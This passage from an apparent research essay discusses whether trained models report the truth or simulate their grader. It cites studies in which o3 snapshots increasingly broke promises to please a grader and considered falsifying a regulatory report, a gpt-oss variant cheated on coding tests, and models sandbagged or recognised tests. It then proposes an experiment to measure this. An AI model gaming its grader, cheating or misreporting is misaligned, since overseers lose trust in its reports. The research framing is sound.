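The reward-seeking study by Højmark and colleagues is less encouraging. A late snapshot of o3 was far more willing than an earlier one to break a promise if it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task. The researchers also looked at harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They again used pairs of copies with opposite beliefs, this time setting the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership or users, or against the requirements of an imaginary European law.

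Across four snapshots and 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided increasingly with the grader as training went on. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. A task that tempted the model to falsify a report to regulators showed the same widening gap as the broken promises.

Training that rewards cheating can produce an even larger effect. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on programming tests. Swapping the beliefs about what the grader wanted changed how often the original model used one coding style by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the cheating version.

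If training favoured neither following the grader nor following the developers, we would have no reason to expect a steady drift towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that following the grader works in almost every training environment, so longer and more varied training is more likely to produce it. Their evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, and the drift was weak or uncertain on some tasks. The evidence also concerns the model's actions rather than what it reported about the world, although falsifying a report comes close to misreporting what it knows.

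The weak-to-strong results and the o3 results may be compatible, because weak-to-strong experiments usually involve brief training on a limited number of labels, while o3 went through a long run of reinforcement learning. Brief training on an overseer's verdicts can get a model to use what it already knows, but longer training gives it more opportunity and more reason to learn about the overseer. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy decline late in training, which fits this explanation. So does the sandbagging study, in which reinforcement learning without imitation led to exploitation. But these studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

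### An experiment that could tell the reporters apart

A high PGR rules out one kind of simulator. In the table, a weak teacher, a group of experts and three possible models judge whether three bridges are safe:

| Bridge | Truth | Weak teacher | Experts | Direct translator | Simulator of the teacher | Simulator of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
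| B | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| C | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |

Researchers need an answer key to calculate a PGR, so they can use only bridges like A and B. The simulator of the teacher gets B wrong and scores zero. The direct translator and the simulator of the experts both get a PGR of 1. Only bridge C separates them, but the experts' answer for it would be wrong, so scoring against that answer would penalize the direct translator. Adding more questions that the experts can answer doesn't help.

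Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a model with itself, and researchers could adapt their design to factual questions. They would leave the evidence about bridge C alone and change only what the model believes about its evaluator. One copy would learn from invented documents that the evaluator thinks such bridges are safe, and another that the evaluator thinks they are unsafe. The measure would be

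S = P("safe" | evaluator believes safe) − P("safe" | evaluator believes unsafe)

A direct translator would give the same answer both times, so S would be 0, while a perfect simulator of the evaluator would have an S of 1. Measuring S would not require knowing whether the bridge was safe.

The main difficulty is that a sensible model might treat an evaluator's opinion as evidence about the bridge. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem: models that learned what one party wanted tended to assume that others wanted it too. They solved it by giving two parties opposite preferences and then swapping them. The documents could likewise describe an equally credible group of engineers who disagree with the evaluator, and then swap their opinions, so that an honest model would have no more reason to follow the evaluator than to follow the engineers.

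Stating the evaluator's belief in the prompt would probably not work. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised such a prompt as a test and chose the answer they thought would look good. Invented documents avoid this problem for now, but a more capable model might notice that someone had tampered with its beliefs. A result near zero would also be hard to interpret, since the model might have failed to recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked their method by first training models to please a particular party, and the method usually identified the right party. An experiment on facts would need the same kind of check, with models trained to be translators or simulators on questions whose answers the experimenters knew.

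Looking inside the model might be a more direct test. Højmark and colleagues cite findings from Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. If doing the same to another model changed its answer about the diamond, developers would have good reason to distrust the original answer. They still couldn't assume the new answer was true, because a model that stops predicting its grader may be predicting someone else instead.
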